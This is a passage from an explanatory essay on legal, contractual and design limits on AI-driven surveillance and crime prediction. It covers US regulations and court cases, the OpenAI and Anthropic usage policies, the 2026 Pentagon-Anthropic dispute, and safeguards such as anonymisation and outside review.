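A federal regulation, 28 CFR Part 23, is more useful for limiting lists of names. It covers criminal intelligence systems that run on certain federal grants. These systems may keep information on a person only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime, and information on political or religious views only if it also relates directly to that crime. A flag that is right once in 1,100 cases, as in the example of software scanning 10 million accounts, would fall far short of reasonable suspicion. But the regulation doesn't cover a system that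 a city pays for itself. The Privacy Act sets a similar rule for federal agencies, with a broad exception for authorised law enforcement.

Recent cases concern foreign citizens living in the United States. At a trial in July 2025, an official described the review of 5,000 student protesters' names. In September, Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by singling out non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. In October, three unions, including the United Auto Workers, sued over the monitoring of visa holders' posts. They argued that fear had led members to delete posts and avoid union activities. This alleged harm is closer to the concrete harm missing in *Laird*.

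### What AI companies forbid

A company can set limits for customers in any country. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban crime prediction in wording that closely follows the AI Act's. A police force in Texas or Kenya that uses OpenAI's models has therefore agreed to a version of the European rule. OpenAI must also approve any law enforcement, intelligence or national security use.

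Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter on police. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Customers may not use Anthropic's models for "predictive policing", to suggest whom officers should investigate, or to track people's online activities without consent, even by analysing data they already hold. The policy would rule out the list of names even if the police had other evidence.

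The ministry could more easily comply with the policy of Anthropic, which permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis" as long as it doesn't serve a forbidden purpose. OpenAI would probably treat the project as a national security use that needs its approval. If the ministry also sorted novelists by their politics, it would breach OpenAI's ban on classifying individuals to infer sensitive facts about them.

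Both companies can make exceptions for governments. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* allowed selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence but kept the ban on domestic surveillance. A clause in the current policy lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if the company considers the safeguards adequate, but does not specify any restrictions that must always remain.

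These terms also stop working once a customer runs a model on its own computers. TechSpot reported in 2025 that Chinese users had sought ChatGPT's help with a surveillance tool that ran on Llama, a model that Meta lets people download. OpenAI could ban the users' accounts but couldn't shut down the tool.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American agencies had already complained that Anthropic's limits on law enforcement use hindered their work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. The dispute became public in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March.

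Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that her order still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions.

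Stanciuc also reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. Technical limits can therefore work, but in this case the judges accepted them as a reason to treat the company as a security risk, which other suppliers will have noticed.

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic. The agreement allows "all lawful purposes", but after criticism the parties added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists further protections. The models run only in the cloud, behind filters that OpenAI operates, security-cleared OpenAI staff are involved, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new contract.

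Those filters and staff are better protection than the wording. Suppose an analyst has the model score every Spanish-language post about Venezuela. Many of the posts will come from Americans, but the analyst can truthfully say they didn't intend to surveil Americans. The clause doesn't protect the Venezuelans at all. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the new wording answered the questions about the old one. But he added that people's safety shouldn't depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

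### Safer designs and the problem of secrecy

A government can also design its system to make misuse difficult. The table compares five choices and what happens to each if the system is secret.

| Design choice | Danger it lowers | If the system is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only for whole countries | Officials single out a province, a minority or a person | Still works, but outsiders can't check it |
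| No names of authors or users | A leak or a new government turns the data into a list of suspects | Still works, but outsiders can't check it |
| Published error rates | Officials treat a weak flag as proof | Fails |
| Outside review | The agency judges its own work | Works if the reviewers have security clearance |
| A right to contest | A wrong label follows someone for years | Fails if nobody tells the person |

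Leaving out names may not hide a novelist's identity, because analysts need quotations to check a model's reading of a novel, and anyone can find the author by searching for a quoted sentence. A university or national library could hold the books and quotations and send the ministry only the yearly figure. Even that figure can expose writers where few books are published. A score based on three Kabyle novels is almost a score for three novelists, so the library should withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, 30 books.

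Security officials object that openness would ruin the system. Writers and militants who know what a model looks for can avoid it, a published list of dangerous countries would offend their governments, and police can't warn a suspect that they are watching him.

These are good reasons to hide the instructions, the current warnings and the names of suspects, but not totals. The police could publish how many accounts they flagged last year and how many of the owners committed a violent offence, without helping anyone evade the software. The ministry could keep its forecasts sealed for five years and then publish them with the results. The AI Act won't force the police to publish these totals, because their high-risk systems go into a part of the EU's register that the public can't see.

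Outside reviewers can work in secret. After a 2020 constitutional ruling, Germany created an independent council, which includes former senior judges, to review its foreign intelligence service's surveillance. Such a body could test a model on posts by people whose later behaviour is known, and order the agency to delete files. But it depends on the agency for information, and its public reports can't reveal much.

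The right to contest is weakened most. Police can tell people about a file after an investigation ends, and Britain has a tribunal that hears complaints from people who only suspect that an agency has watched them. The European Court of Human Rights accepts this kind of remedy. It is little use to a novelist in Algiers who has no reason to suspect that a ministry in Berlin has scored her book. If the ministry never records her name, she also has no record to contest.
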